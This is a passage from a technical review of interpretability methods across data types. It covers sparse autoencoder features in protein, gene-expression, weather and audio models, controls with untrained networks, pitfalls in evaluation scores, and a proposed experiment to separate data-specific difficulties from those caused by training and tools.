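Two networks can represent the same four features in two dimensions, each storing them as two opposite pairs, but pair them differently. The first network pairs dog with car and red with round, while the second pairs dog with red and car with round. Each network's table of overlaps between features has four entries of 1, for each feature with itself, four entries of −1, for the opposite pairs, and 0 everywhere else. The squares in each table therefore add up to 8. When the two tables are multiplied entry by entry, the products add up to only 4, because the entries of −1 are in different places and each is multiplied by 0. The similarity score is 4/8, or 0.5, even though both networks represent the same features.

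Suppose two other networks each have four dimensions and represent four features at right angles. If they share only three of those features, their score is 3/4. They have less in common than the first two networks but score higher because they don't use superposition. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations. They also show that if two networks store the same n features in m dimensions along independent random directions, the expected score is about m/n when m is much smaller than n. A thousand shared features in 100 dimensions would give a score of only about 0.09. Real networks may arrange their features more similarly than this, so the calculation is closer to a worst case.

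This gives another possible reason why larger models seem to have more similar representations. They have more dimensions, so they may need to compress their features less, which would raise their scores even if the features stayed the same. A difference in scores between data types could also come from a difference in superposition. However, the analysis covers only linear global measures, and Liu and colleagues leave extending it to nearest neighbours for future work.

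If superposition hides shared features, a sparse autoencoder should make the similarity between models easier to see. Liu and colleagues trained autoencoders jointly on pairs of image models, including DINO and CLIP, and measured how well a linear map could predict one model's activations from the other's. For most pairs and layers, the autoencoder's units gave better predictions than the original activations. But they had trained the units to predict the other model's activations, and used twice as many units as the activations had dimensions. The improvement is consistent with superposition, but another nonlinear method with as many outputs might have achieved it too.

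### Networks that agree but remain unreadable

Even if all networks converge on similar representations, it doesn't follow that one interpretability method will eventually work for all of them, because none of the similarity scores measures whether a person can understand a representation. The neighbour score depends only on the distances between items, which stay the same when a representation is rotated at random. Yet a similar rotation of AlexNet's representation made its individual directions much harder to match with concepts. Two networks could therefore have a perfect neighbour score even if neither had a single neuron that responded to just one feature.

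Two networks can also represent features identically and still have superposition. If both stored a thousand features along the same directions in 100 dimensions, they would get the highest possible score on every measure of similarity. A sparse autoencoder would still have as much trouble separating the features as it would with either network alone, and two runs of the autoencoder could find different units.

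Agreement between two networks' representations would be more useful if people already understood one of the networks, because they could fit a map from its representation to the other's and use the map to transfer labels. Both networks would have to represent the distinctions that the labels make, and researchers have found such agreement between images and text mostly for broad categories. A label such as "car" might transfer well, but a label for a particular make or camera angle might not.

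## Checking features in data that people cannot read

Transferring labels from one network to another requires trustworthy labels. People can check labels for text and photographs by looking at the data. If a unit is labelled "mentions a dog", they can read the sentences on which it is active. Few people can do the same with MALWMRLLPLLA, a fragment of the protein insulin, or with a list of how active two thousand genes are in a cell.

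Features may be hard to interpret because the data contain few properties that a person could recognise. The difficulty may also depend much on the observer, since a biologist recognises more in a protein than a layperson does. Or nobody may yet have recorded the facts needed to check a feature's label, in which case new measurements or databases should make more features interpretable.

### Matching units to a protein database

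A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues. Protein language models such as ESM-2 learn by predicting hidden residues. Researchers often use the Swiss-Prot database to find out what these models' units represent. In it, experts have marked parts of many proteins, such as those that bind a metal or belong to a known family.

The usual score for a match is F1. Researchers choose an activation threshold and count a unit as on wherever it exceeds the threshold. Precision is the share of these residues that have the annotation, and recall is the share of annotated residues where the unit is on. Then

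F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is high only if both are high. Suppose a unit is on at 10 residues, 8 of which bind zinc, and the data contain 16 zinc-binding residues. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.62. *ProtSAE* (2025) tries eight thresholds for each concept and keeps the one with the highest score.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, found that the F1 score penalises units that respond to only a small part of a labelled region. One unit was on at only two positions in the tyrosine recombinase domain, a section of certain proteins that is hundreds of residues long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011, so its F1 would be about 0.02. They therefore calculate recall by domain instead of by residue. The unit was on somewhere in every such domain they tested, so its recall and F1 rise to 1. This score is fairer, but the label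 "tyrosine recombinase" still doesn't explain why the unit is on at those two positions.

In the smallest version of ESM-2, with 8 million parameters, Simon and Zou found up to 2,548 units per layer that matched a Swiss-Prot concept with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. When they shuffled the model's weights, no unit matched a concept, although hundreds each responded to a single kind of amino acid. Matching units to Swiss-Prot concepts therefore distinguished the trained model from the shuffled one, whereas automatic descriptions of text units can get high scores even when the language model's weights are random.

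Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same method to compare two sizes of ESM-2. They found units with an F1 above 0.5 for 233 of 476 concepts in the 3-billion-parameter model. In the 8-million-parameter model, they found such units for 72 concepts with one kind of autoencoder and 95 with another. The type of data and the annotations were the same for both models, so they cannot explain the difference. The larger model probably represents more of these concepts clearly. The autoencoder settings may also have contributed, because 100 units were active at a time for both models, which is nearly a third of the smaller model's 320 dimensions.

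The larger model had units that matched about three quarters of the 256 protein domains, but only 5 or 6 of the 37 motifs, which are short sequence patterns. The scoring may favour domains, since a unit can be on anywhere in a long domain and still count as correct.

Parsan and colleagues also checked a label by its effect on a predicted structure. They steered a unit associated with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, in the direction that should make a protein less hydrophobic. In the predicted structure of the protein myoglobin, the surface area exposed to water grew by 31.5%, as the label would suggest. They concede that a simpler method, such as a supervised linear probe, might have had the same effect.

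### Adding a new reference

If missing reference knowledge is part of the problem, a new kind of reference should let researchers label more units. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) tried this in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, using the shape of the protein's backbone as the reference. They described the 21-residue stretch around each residue by properties such as curvature and twist, and trained a classifier to predict from these where a unit would be on. In one layer of the smallest ESM-2, 61% of the units were significantly associated with residue-level database annotations, and 93% with local geometry. Geometry could also distinguish units that had the same database label.

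The 93% figure is weak evidence that the geometric descriptions are accurate, because a description can be significantly better than chance and still predict a unit poorly. A typical unit is on at about 1% of a protein's residues, so a random classifier scores only about 0.01 on the measure used. The classifier also received some information about which amino acids were present, and the structures were predictions by another network, AlphaFold. Removing units gave better evidence, because it shifted the model's predictions of which residues touch in the direction that the geometric descriptions implied.

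*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) reports that a team of GPT-5 agents described all 16,384 units in a dictionary for the protein model ESMC. *RumiFold* (2026) trained a different dictionary of the same size on ESMC's representations and could use Swiss-Prot to label only 21.3% of its units. The tests probably explain more of this gap than the dictionaries do. A language model can write a description of almost any unit, whether or not a reference exists, whereas *RumiFold* counts a missing annotation as evidence against a label, so its figure is a lower bound.

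### An automatic judge for protein features

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) studied Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures. They separate the question of whether a unit's examples have something in common from the question of whether a description of those examples is true. Automatic labelling often combines the two.

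For the first question, a language model acted as the judge. In each trial, it had to pick which of five stretches of protein the unit was not active on. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and a unit passed if the judge was right in at least half of that unit's trials. Only 17 of 141 units passed. On control examples with a known answer, the judge's accuracy was 17% with a limit of 16 output tokens and 97% with a limit of 512.

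A much simpler rule, based only on which amino acids were highlighted, did as well as the language model. It was right in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the model, and 16 of the 17 units passed under this rule too. The model was apparently detecting little more than a repeated amino acid. However, the prompt had told it to start from the amino acids, so it might make better use of the context with another prompt. The dictionary may also have been a poor test case because it was hardly sparse, with 256 active units for a layer of 384 dimensions. The low pass rate is therefore weak evidence that protein features are hard to interpret.

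For the second question, Jedryszek and Crook turned each description into a prediction that they could check against annotations. To make the check fair, they compared each unit only with residues of the kind named in its description. Suppose that 1% of all residues bind zinc, but 10% of histidines do. A unit that is on at every histidine would find zinc-binding sites ten times as often as chance, even if zinc binding had no effect on it.

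All the claims about amino acids were correct, as expected, because the model that wrote the descriptions had seen the highlighted residues. Claims about the context were correct in 11 of the 16 cases the researchers could test. One unit was active at a particular histidine in nine of the 23 copies of a motif called HRD, a 114-fold enrichment over histidines in general. This unit and four that detected zinc-binding sites did not recur reliably when the researchers trained new autoencoders. A unit can therefore be meaningful even if it does not recur between runs, and discarding unstable units would have removed some of the most interesting ones.

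### Gene activity and its causes

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how active each gene is in individual cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of two such models, Geneformer and scGPT. To label a unit, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and tested whether unusually many belonged to the same known group. If a group contains 1% of all genes, 20 random genes would include 0.2 of its members on average, so finding five would be strong evidence of a connection. Using five databases, Kendiukhov found at least one such connection for 45% to 59% of units in Geneformer and 29% to 34% in scGPT, depending on the layer.

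The labels also give some information about how Geneformer works. Kendiukhov set 50 well-annotated units to zero, one at a time, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For the median unit, the change was 2.36 times as large for genes that fitted the label as for other genes. scGPT showed no such difference, but that test replaced every gene's measured activity with the same value, which may have hidden a difference.

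Even an accurate label for a group of genes doesn't show which gene controls the others. Suppose gene A switches on genes B and C. In ordinary cells, all three rise and fall together, so a unit that responds to all three can be correctly labeled with their shared function. But the same pattern would appear if B switched on A and C. An experimenter can tell the two cases apart by suppressing B, which leaves A and C unchanged in the first case and reduces both in the second.

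Kendiukhov therefore used data from experiments that had suppressed one gene at a time in living cells. For 92 of the 100 genes tested, suppression significantly changed at least one Geneformer unit. The 100 included 48 transcription factors, which switch other genes on or off and whose known targets are listed in the TRRUST database. The units that changed matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48. With autoencoders trained on a wider range of tissues, the number rose to 5, but none of the original 3 was among them, so chance may account for much of both results.

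Kendiukhov concludes that these models have learned which genes act together but very little about which genes control which, and that the limitation lies in Geneformer rather than in the autoencoder. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. The control experiment changed the cells used to train the autoencoder, but not its size or sparsity. TRRUST also lists only a fraction of the real targets, and an average of only 2.5 units responded to each suppressed gene, which left few chances for a match. It would help to know how many of the 48 factors, when suppressed, cause a detectable change in the measurements of their known targets. If suppressing a factor barely affects its targets in these cells, the units could not be expected to respond to them.

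### Storms as a reference

Weather models produce representations that look like meaningless maps, but meteorologists have detailed records of the weather at the time. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, used such records to examine GraphCast, which represents the atmosphere at about 41,000 points around the globe. They compared its units with maps on which people had marked tropical cyclones. Only about one point in 10,000 lay inside a cyclone, but the best unit had an F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron.

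Two other units followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice through the year, even though GraphCast neither receives nor predicts sea ice. MacMillan and Ouellette caution that they have shown only a correlation. Sea ice has a strong yearly cycle, so any unit with a similar cycle would seem to follow it. A better test would be whether the units also reflect years with unusually little ice. An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also produced units with daily and yearly cycles, though its most active units mainly marked fixed regions of the globe.

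MacMillan and Ouellette then changed the cyclone unit during a forecast of Hurricane Ida. Increasing it strengthened the predicted storm, and decreasing it weakened the storm. The largest increase made the storm grow uncontrollably. With the other changes, the forecast largely conserved air mass and kept winds and pressure in the balance that physics requires around a hurricane. There is no comparable law for checking whether an edited sentence is still reasonable. However, these physical checks test whether the forecast is possible, not whether the unit represents a cyclone. As they acknowledge, later layers may have repaired the disturbance.

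Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, examined GraphCast in more detail, using records of 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. They measured how well each unit matched a storm's position, intensity and surrounding pattern of air pressure. For position, they used the F1 score between the points where a unit was active and the points the storm covered. If a storm covers 10 points and a unit is active at 14, with 6 in common, the F1 is (2 × 6)/(10 + 14), or 0.5. The best unit in their main autoencoder had a median F1 of 0.51, and the next best had 0.20.

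No single unit contained everything about a cyclone. To measure how widely a property was spread, Liu and colleagues converted the units' scores into shares p of the total and calculated 1/Σp², which is 1 if one unit has the whole total and 4 if four units have equal shares. The result was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for the pressure pattern and 703 for intensity, although the intensity measure gives a positive score to any unit that does better than one that is never active. The pattern was similar in four more autoencoders trained with different seeds, even though the individual units changed.

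The storm records also made it possible to compare units with a storm's later position. In the first seven of GraphCast's 16 layers, the best position unit matched the storm's current position at least as well as its position six hours later. From the eighth layer on, it matched the later position better. Someone who compared a deep unit only with the current weather map might have mistaken it for a poor cyclone detector.

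The researchers chose the properties for these comparisons in advance, and Liu and colleagues note that the comparisons don't show whether GraphCast uses the units for its forecasts. The pressure measurements also come from ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that GraphCast was trained on, so the storm tracks are a more independent reference.

### Labels for sounds

People can listen to a recording, but the audio tokens that activate a unit are often too short to recognise. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) also consider existing audio models worse at summarising sounds than language models are at summarising text. They therefore used software to measure the pitch, loudness and brightness of recordings, and trained linear probes to predict these measurements from the units of autoencoders for several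 audio models.

The probes identified the right pitch out of 66 possibilities 75% to 87% of the time. They identified the right loudness out of 20 levels in 17% to 63% of cases, and the right brightness in 17% to 46%. The result for pitch held for EnCodec despite its wide filters. But each probe combined all the units, so its accuracy doesn't show that individual units have a clear meaning. Adding a probe's weights to the units changed the targeted property in a recording while largely preserving the others.

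Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, used captions instead of measurements. For each unit in an audio-language model, they selected four clips, had another model caption them, and asked a language model what the captions had in common. They chose the clips by multiplying the unit's average activation over a clip by the share of the clip during which it was active, which favours sustained sounds over brief ones. A clip scores 1 if the unit has a value of 1 throughout, but 0.25 if the unit has a value of 4 for a quarter of the clip and is inactive for the rest.

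Experts rated the labels for 50 random concepts 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for labels of the model's original neurons. However, they heard only the clips that best represented each concept, so they could judge whether a label fitted those clips, but not whether the unit was also active on quite different sounds or inactive on other sounds that fitted the label. Steering provides some further support for the labels. When Faisal and colleagues increased the activation of units related to happiness, the model reclassified a speaker from neutral to happy in 75% of cases.

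### Known and unknown concepts

Scientific data are easier to check than text in some ways and harder in others. Researchers can check many features of a weather model against independent measurements, such as the pressure in a storm, but no instrument measures whether a sentence is sarcastic. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script unit was one of the easier text features to check. Simon and Zou see the same potential for independent checks in protein annotations, but add that interpreting biological features requires expertise, which makes evaluation harder than for language or images.

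This advantage depends on whether somebody has already recorded the concept. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a leading database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 entries in 2025, because identifying a motif by experiment takes a lot of work. Gaps like these make low scores ambiguous. If a unit is on in ten proteins and only six have the matching annotation, the other four could be errors or proteins whose annotations are missing. Simon and Zou use such cases to suggest annotations that the database may lack.

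The gaps are a particular problem because sparse autoencoders may be best at finding new concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review evidence that these autoencoders do no better than simple methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or steer. They argue that the autoencoders are more useful for questions such as what makes people click on a headline, where nobody can name the concept in advance. A person can check the answer by reading headlines, because the concept is usually familiar once someone points it out. A new pattern in proteins, by contrast, may have no name or annotation.

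Scientific data are therefore easier to check than text for concepts that somebody has already measured, but harder for concepts that nobody has thought to look for. Much of the difficulty with scientific data comes from missing references, and the work on protein geometry suggests that better ones can reduce it. But more measurements may not be enough in every field. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that researchers disagree about what counts as a coherent feature in a changing physical system such as the atmosphere, so even complete records might not settle which label is correct. For proteins, Jedryszek and Crook expect that claims beyond the existing annotations may need laboratory experiments.

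## Experiments that would separate general from data-specific difficulties

Sparse autoencoder units change from one training run to the next in models of text, images, sound and weather. The cause could be common to all representation learning, or it could be the sparse autoencoders themselves, which would then produce unstable units wherever they are used. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that every conclusion about how a network works depends on the measurements behind it. They recommend repeating an analysis under different conditions to see which results stay the same.

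An experiment that separates the three views would have to vary the data type, the training and the tool independently. It would also have to measure the score of a network that has learned nothing, and check whether the features that score well are the right ones.

### Networks that have learned nothing

In one neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analyses of the time identified regions of its brain as predictive of social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to interpretability research, where probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

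Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with the same models before training. They also compared each trained model with two versions in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. One of these versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. As a further control, they gave the trained model random noise in place of each token, so that no token had a consistent vector.

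For each version, they trained autoencoders at several layers, with 32 active units per token, and had a language model describe 100 units from each. They then gave the language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to judge from a unit's description whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

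In the largest model, the scores for trained and untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the untrained versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues add that Bricken and colleagues found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer networks. The gap between trained and untrained scores therefore seems to depend on network size, which is a reason not to compare a large text model with a small audio model.

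Part of the explanation is that a unit active on a single word is easy to describe, whether or not the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a unit active on one token and 3 bits for a unit equally active on eight. In trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, but in untrained ones the units remained tied to one or a few tokens. A commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports, second-hand, that other researchers considered the results valid but partly due to the automatic labelling. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score doesn't show whether autoencoders find anything extra in trained models.

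An untrained network can have sparse features because it passes on structure already in its input. If an input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz with most of z at zero, then multiplying by any weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. Untrained networks are therefore useful for separating general difficulties from data-specific ones. Suppose trained networks score 85 for interpretability on text and 65 on sound. If untrained networks score 75 and 55, the whole 20-point gap was there before training and must come from the data or from how the network takes in the data. If untrained networks score 55 on both, the gap arose during training.

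The subtraction is imperfect because random networks can add apparent structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network, the outputs were only slightly sparser for structured inputs than for Gaussian noise. Each data type therefore needs a noise control as well as an untrained-network control.

The control may be more useful for some types of data than for others. Heap and colleagues describe research by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that a concept in language is often rare and tied to particular words, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. Shuffling a protein model's weights also made a clear difference in Simon and Zou's study. But these studies differed in their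 tests as well as their data, so we can't tell which made the control more informative.

### Autoencoders that have learned very little

Randomising the network still lets the autoencoder learn freely. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) instead kept the trained language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and restricted what the autoencoder could learn about them. In the first version, the dictionary directions stayed at random values while the encoder learned to use them. In the second, each direction could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder's templates stayed random.

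The table gives results for one layer of Gemma, with 73,728 units, of which 160 are active on average. Detection measures how accurately the best one or five units identify a concept, such as the topic of a news story, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing test replaces, for example, the unit values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The score is the average of how often the intended fact changes (the city is now in Japan) and how often other facts stay the same (people there still speak French).

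| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Detection, one unit | Detection, five units | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Directions close to random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random templates | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted autoencoders match the trained ones, citing in their abstract scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for detection and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But these scores come from two different restricted versions, the 0.69 from one with random directions and the 0.73 from one whose directions could move a little. No single restricted version does well on every measure. The version with random directions scored only 0.554 on editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 because it would never change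 the intended fact and always preserve the others. Over three training runs per version, in two layers of Gemma and one of Llama, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-unit detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

The autoencoder could also have learned a good deal about the model's features within the limit of 0.8. A direction can have a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting point and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a cosine of 0.31 with such a feature, the editing score fell only from 0.728 to 0.681.

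The automatic descriptions are the most worrying case. Units that stayed close to their random directions scored 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. With random templates, though, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues call their results a criticism of the evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Outside text, they only looked at the pictures that activated units in CLIP. Some trained units were clearly more coherent than random ones, but many at two of the four layers were ambiguous. They gave no scores for this check, so their work doesn't show whether the control is harder to beat for text or for images.

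### Features known in advance

Researchers can check whether an autoencoder has found the right features if they choose the features themselves. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder 3,200 units and a target of 20 active ones. When all features were equally common, an autoencoder that keeps only the largest values for each input recovered 99.9% of the features. A similar autoencoder that keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance.

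When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the first method recovered 43% of the features and the other three types of autoencoder recovered 7% to 9%, yet all four explained 71% of the variance. The other three could match the first because the few features they found were the common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of the times any feature is active. Two data types could therefore give equal reconstruction scores even if the autoencoder had found most of the features in one and hardly any in the other.

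The difference between finding 3 features and finding nearly all 3,200 came entirely from the tool, which supports the training-and-tools view for artificial data. Korznikov and colleagues think the better autoencoder's advantage doesn't carry over to real language models, because restricted versions of it also scored well on Gemma. But if those scores don't reveal whether an autoencoder has found the right features, they can't show that the advantage has disappeared.

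*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used real language models and controlled which concepts appeared in the text. A grammar produced about 382,000 training sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most autoencoder units for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B predicted only one of these concepts, though the best prediction of a concept generally took about ten units. The concepts were well separated on the usual correlational measures.

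Steering gave a different result. Mueller and colleagues took the best unit for each concept, set it to five times its highest observed value, and measured the change in every concept at the model's last layer. They defined selectivity as the change in the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes in the others. A score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and how strongly the concepts were correlated in training.

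The sum makes these scores look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts each value of the other concepts separately. Steering a unit for past tense can affect nine such values (two for voice, three for sentiment and four for subject), so if each side effect is a third as large as the intended effect, the selectivity is 0.33. Setting a unit to five times its maximum may also push the model into unusual states. Even so, steering a unit that detects only one concept can evidently affect others. The effects of steering two units together were almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interactions between units don't explain these side effects. A comparison of data types should therefore test both detection and steering, using the same tests for each type.

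Knowing the true factors doesn't guarantee a fair score either. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on representations they built by hand. One popular score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with one number in the representation and averages the correlations. Suppose a representation mixes two factors with equal variance into 3z₁ + 2z₂ and 2z₁ + 3z₂. If the factors are independent, each number has a correlation of 3/√13, or 0.83, with its factor. If the factors have a correlation of 0.9, this rises to 0.98, although the mixing is the same. So if loudness and pitch are more strongly correlated in a set of recordings than shape and colour are in a set of pictures, the audio model will seem better disentangled than an image model that mixes its factors in the same way.

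The same score stayed at 1 when the representation kept only one of ten independent factors, because it leaves out factors that have no match in the representation. It reached 0.83 for pure noise when there were only twice as many examples as numbers in the representation. Joshi and colleagues warn that tests of language models often have even fewer examples relative to the size of the representation. Their formula suggests a smaller problem in that case. It puts the chance level at roughly √(2 ln m / n) for m numbers and n examples, which is 0.18 for 4,096 numbers and 500 examples. Because the chance level varies with the set-up, it is safest to follow their advice and measure it with a noise representation each time.

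Another popular measure, R², measures how well a linear combination of all the numbers in a representation predicts each factor. It remained reliable in these tests despite noise and correlated factors. But any linear mixture of the factors gets a perfect score, so R² can't be used to tell whether individual directions are readable.

Even listing the true factors involves a choice. Joshi and colleagues describe an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so only two of the four can vary freely. A network that represents only temperature and current has all the information, but it may score lower for leaving out voltage.

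### The same scenes in four forms

These controls suggest a design in which every data type describes the same events. A computer could simulate a ball falling onto a table, with its size, material, height and point of impact chosen independently. It would produce a picture of the ball before the fall, a stereo recording of the impact, a sentence describing the event, and readings from vibration sensors under the table. Colour would be a bad factor to use, because a microphone can't detect it. Impact speed would repeat the problem of the circuit, because height already determines it. Before training the networks they plan to interpret, researchers would use ordinary classifiers to check that each of the four forms reveals each factor about equally well.

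They would then train a separate network for every combination of data type, architecture, size and objective. Four data types and two choices for each of the others would require 32 networks, or 96 with three random seeds. Training two kinds of autoencoder at three levels of L0 on each of the 96 would require 576 autoencoders, plus another 576 for untrained copies of the networks. This is practical if the networks are small.

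Some choices that look equal would still favour one type of data. With 32 active units per token, a picture of 49 patches would have 1,568 active units and a sentence of 12 tokens only 384. The researchers should therefore compare results over a range of L0, both per token and per scene. The training loss may also differ. A network that fills in missing words normally uses cross-entropy, which can favour polysemantic neurons, while one that fills in missing sound may use squared error. The researchers could use cross-entropy for every network if they converted pictures, sounds and sensor readings into tokens from a fixed list, as Chronos does with time series.

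Earlier projects have parts of this design. *Cross-Modal Scene Networks* (2016) trained networks on scenes shown as photographs, drawings and written descriptions. The photographs and drawings went through the same architecture with different weights, but the descriptions needed a different kind of encoder, so the data type and the architecture changed together. The networks also shared their later layers so that units would respond to a car, for example, in every form. *Neural Multisensory Scene Inference* (2019) learned a single representation of three-dimensional scenes from vision, touch and sound. Its simulated scenes could supply matched data, but the crossed design would need a separate network for each sense. Neither project set out to compare how interpretable different data types are. Colin and colleagues compared six image models that differed in training but used the same data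 type, which corresponds to a single row of the full design.

### Reading the results

Two hypothetical examples show what training networks on each combination of two data types and two objectives would reveal. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are corrected for the scores of untrained networks.

| First example | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 80 | 60 |
| Audio | 74 | 54 |

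Supervised training raises the score by 20 points for both images and audio, so the average effect of the objective is 20 points, and the interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is zero. Images score 6 points higher than audio under either objective, so the effect of the data type is 6 points. Someone who compared only a supervised image model with a self-supervised audio model would see a gap of 26 points (80 − 54) and might attribute all of it to the data type. Most existing comparisons between data types have this weakness.

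| Second example | Supervised | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 80 | 60 |
| Audio | 54 | 74 |

Here supervised training adds 20 points for images and subtracts 20 for audio, so the average effect of the objective is zero. The average effect of the data type is 6 points, because images average 70 and audio 64, but images lead by 26 points under supervised training and trail by 14 under self-supervised training. The interaction is 20 − (−20), or 40 points, which is much larger than either average effect. Because the effect of each factor depends on the other, it would make little sense to ask whether data or training matters more.

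The experiment would need enough runs to detect such patterns. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, three runs per cell give a standard error of 5/√3, or 2.9 points, for the effect of the data type. A difference of 6 points would then be barely convincing. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large.

The three views lead to different expectations:

| View | Changing the data type | Changing the objective, architecture or autoencoder |
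|---|---|---|
| General | Little effect | Little effect, with difficulties in every trained network |
| Data-specific | Large effect, in the same direction throughout | Little effect on the order of the data types |
| Training-and-tools | Little effect once the rest is equal | Large effect with every data type |

The first example favours the training-and-tools view. The second doesn't fit any of the three views as stated, though a developer might find it somewhat reassuring, since audio reaches 74 with the right objective, not far below the 80 that images reach.

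The general view is the hardest to confirm, because an insensitive test would also give similar scores everywhere. To rule this out, researchers would need to include a hand-built network with one neuron for each factor and check that it scored far above the others. A version of the general view based on superposition predicts that difficulties shrink as layers become wide enough for all their features, and that this happens at about the same width for every data type. The forecasting model PatchTST, which seemed to work without superposition, fits this version.

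A supporter of the data-specific view could object that a falling ball described in one sentence lacks what makes real data difficult. Real recordings contain echoes and several sources at once, and real text contains many rare words. The researchers could test this by adding these properties one at a time. For example, they could put more balls into every scene, which would make all four forms denser, and then add echoes to the recordings alone. If the audio score fell only when they added the echoes, they would have found a difficulty specific to sound and would know that echoes caused it.

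## How far interpretability methods carry over between data types

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment with matched scenes, but researchers have already applied most interpretability methods to types of data other than the ones the methods were developed for. A method can carry over to different degrees. It may produce maps, scores or units for the new model, and people may also understand this output. The most demanding test is whether acting on the output, for example by removing an input or steering with a unit, changes the model's behavior as the explanation predicts.

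### Saliency maps

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it affects a model's output. For a photograph, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input value changes slightly. This method can be applied to any network trained by gradient descent, so it is as easy to use on sound or hospital records as on images.

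Doubts about what saliency maps explain began with images. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers and found that some popular methods still produced much the same maps, because they mostly traced edges in the picture regardless of what the network had learned. Maps made from plain gradients did change, so the check ruled out particular methods rather than the whole approach. Heap and colleagues later applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders by comparing trained and untrained language models.

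Sound poses its own problem for saliency maps. *From Black Box to Biomarker* (Plantinga, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study of a model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech, cites earlier work in which the maps were noisy and scattered across the recording. Breathiness can last through a whole recording, so a map has no particular region to highlight. Even if a map highlights a pause, a doctor still doesn't know whether the model responds to the length of the pause or to the sound of breathing in it.

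*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called TI-SAE and compares it with saliency maps on models that predict death, readmission or a long hospital stay from 48 hours of intensive-care data. TI-SAE is a sparse autoencoder in which each unit covers a few of about 135 measured variables and up to four stretches of time. A unit might represent low blood pressure and a rising dose of medication over one afternoon. A second network then selects the units that matter for each patient's prediction.

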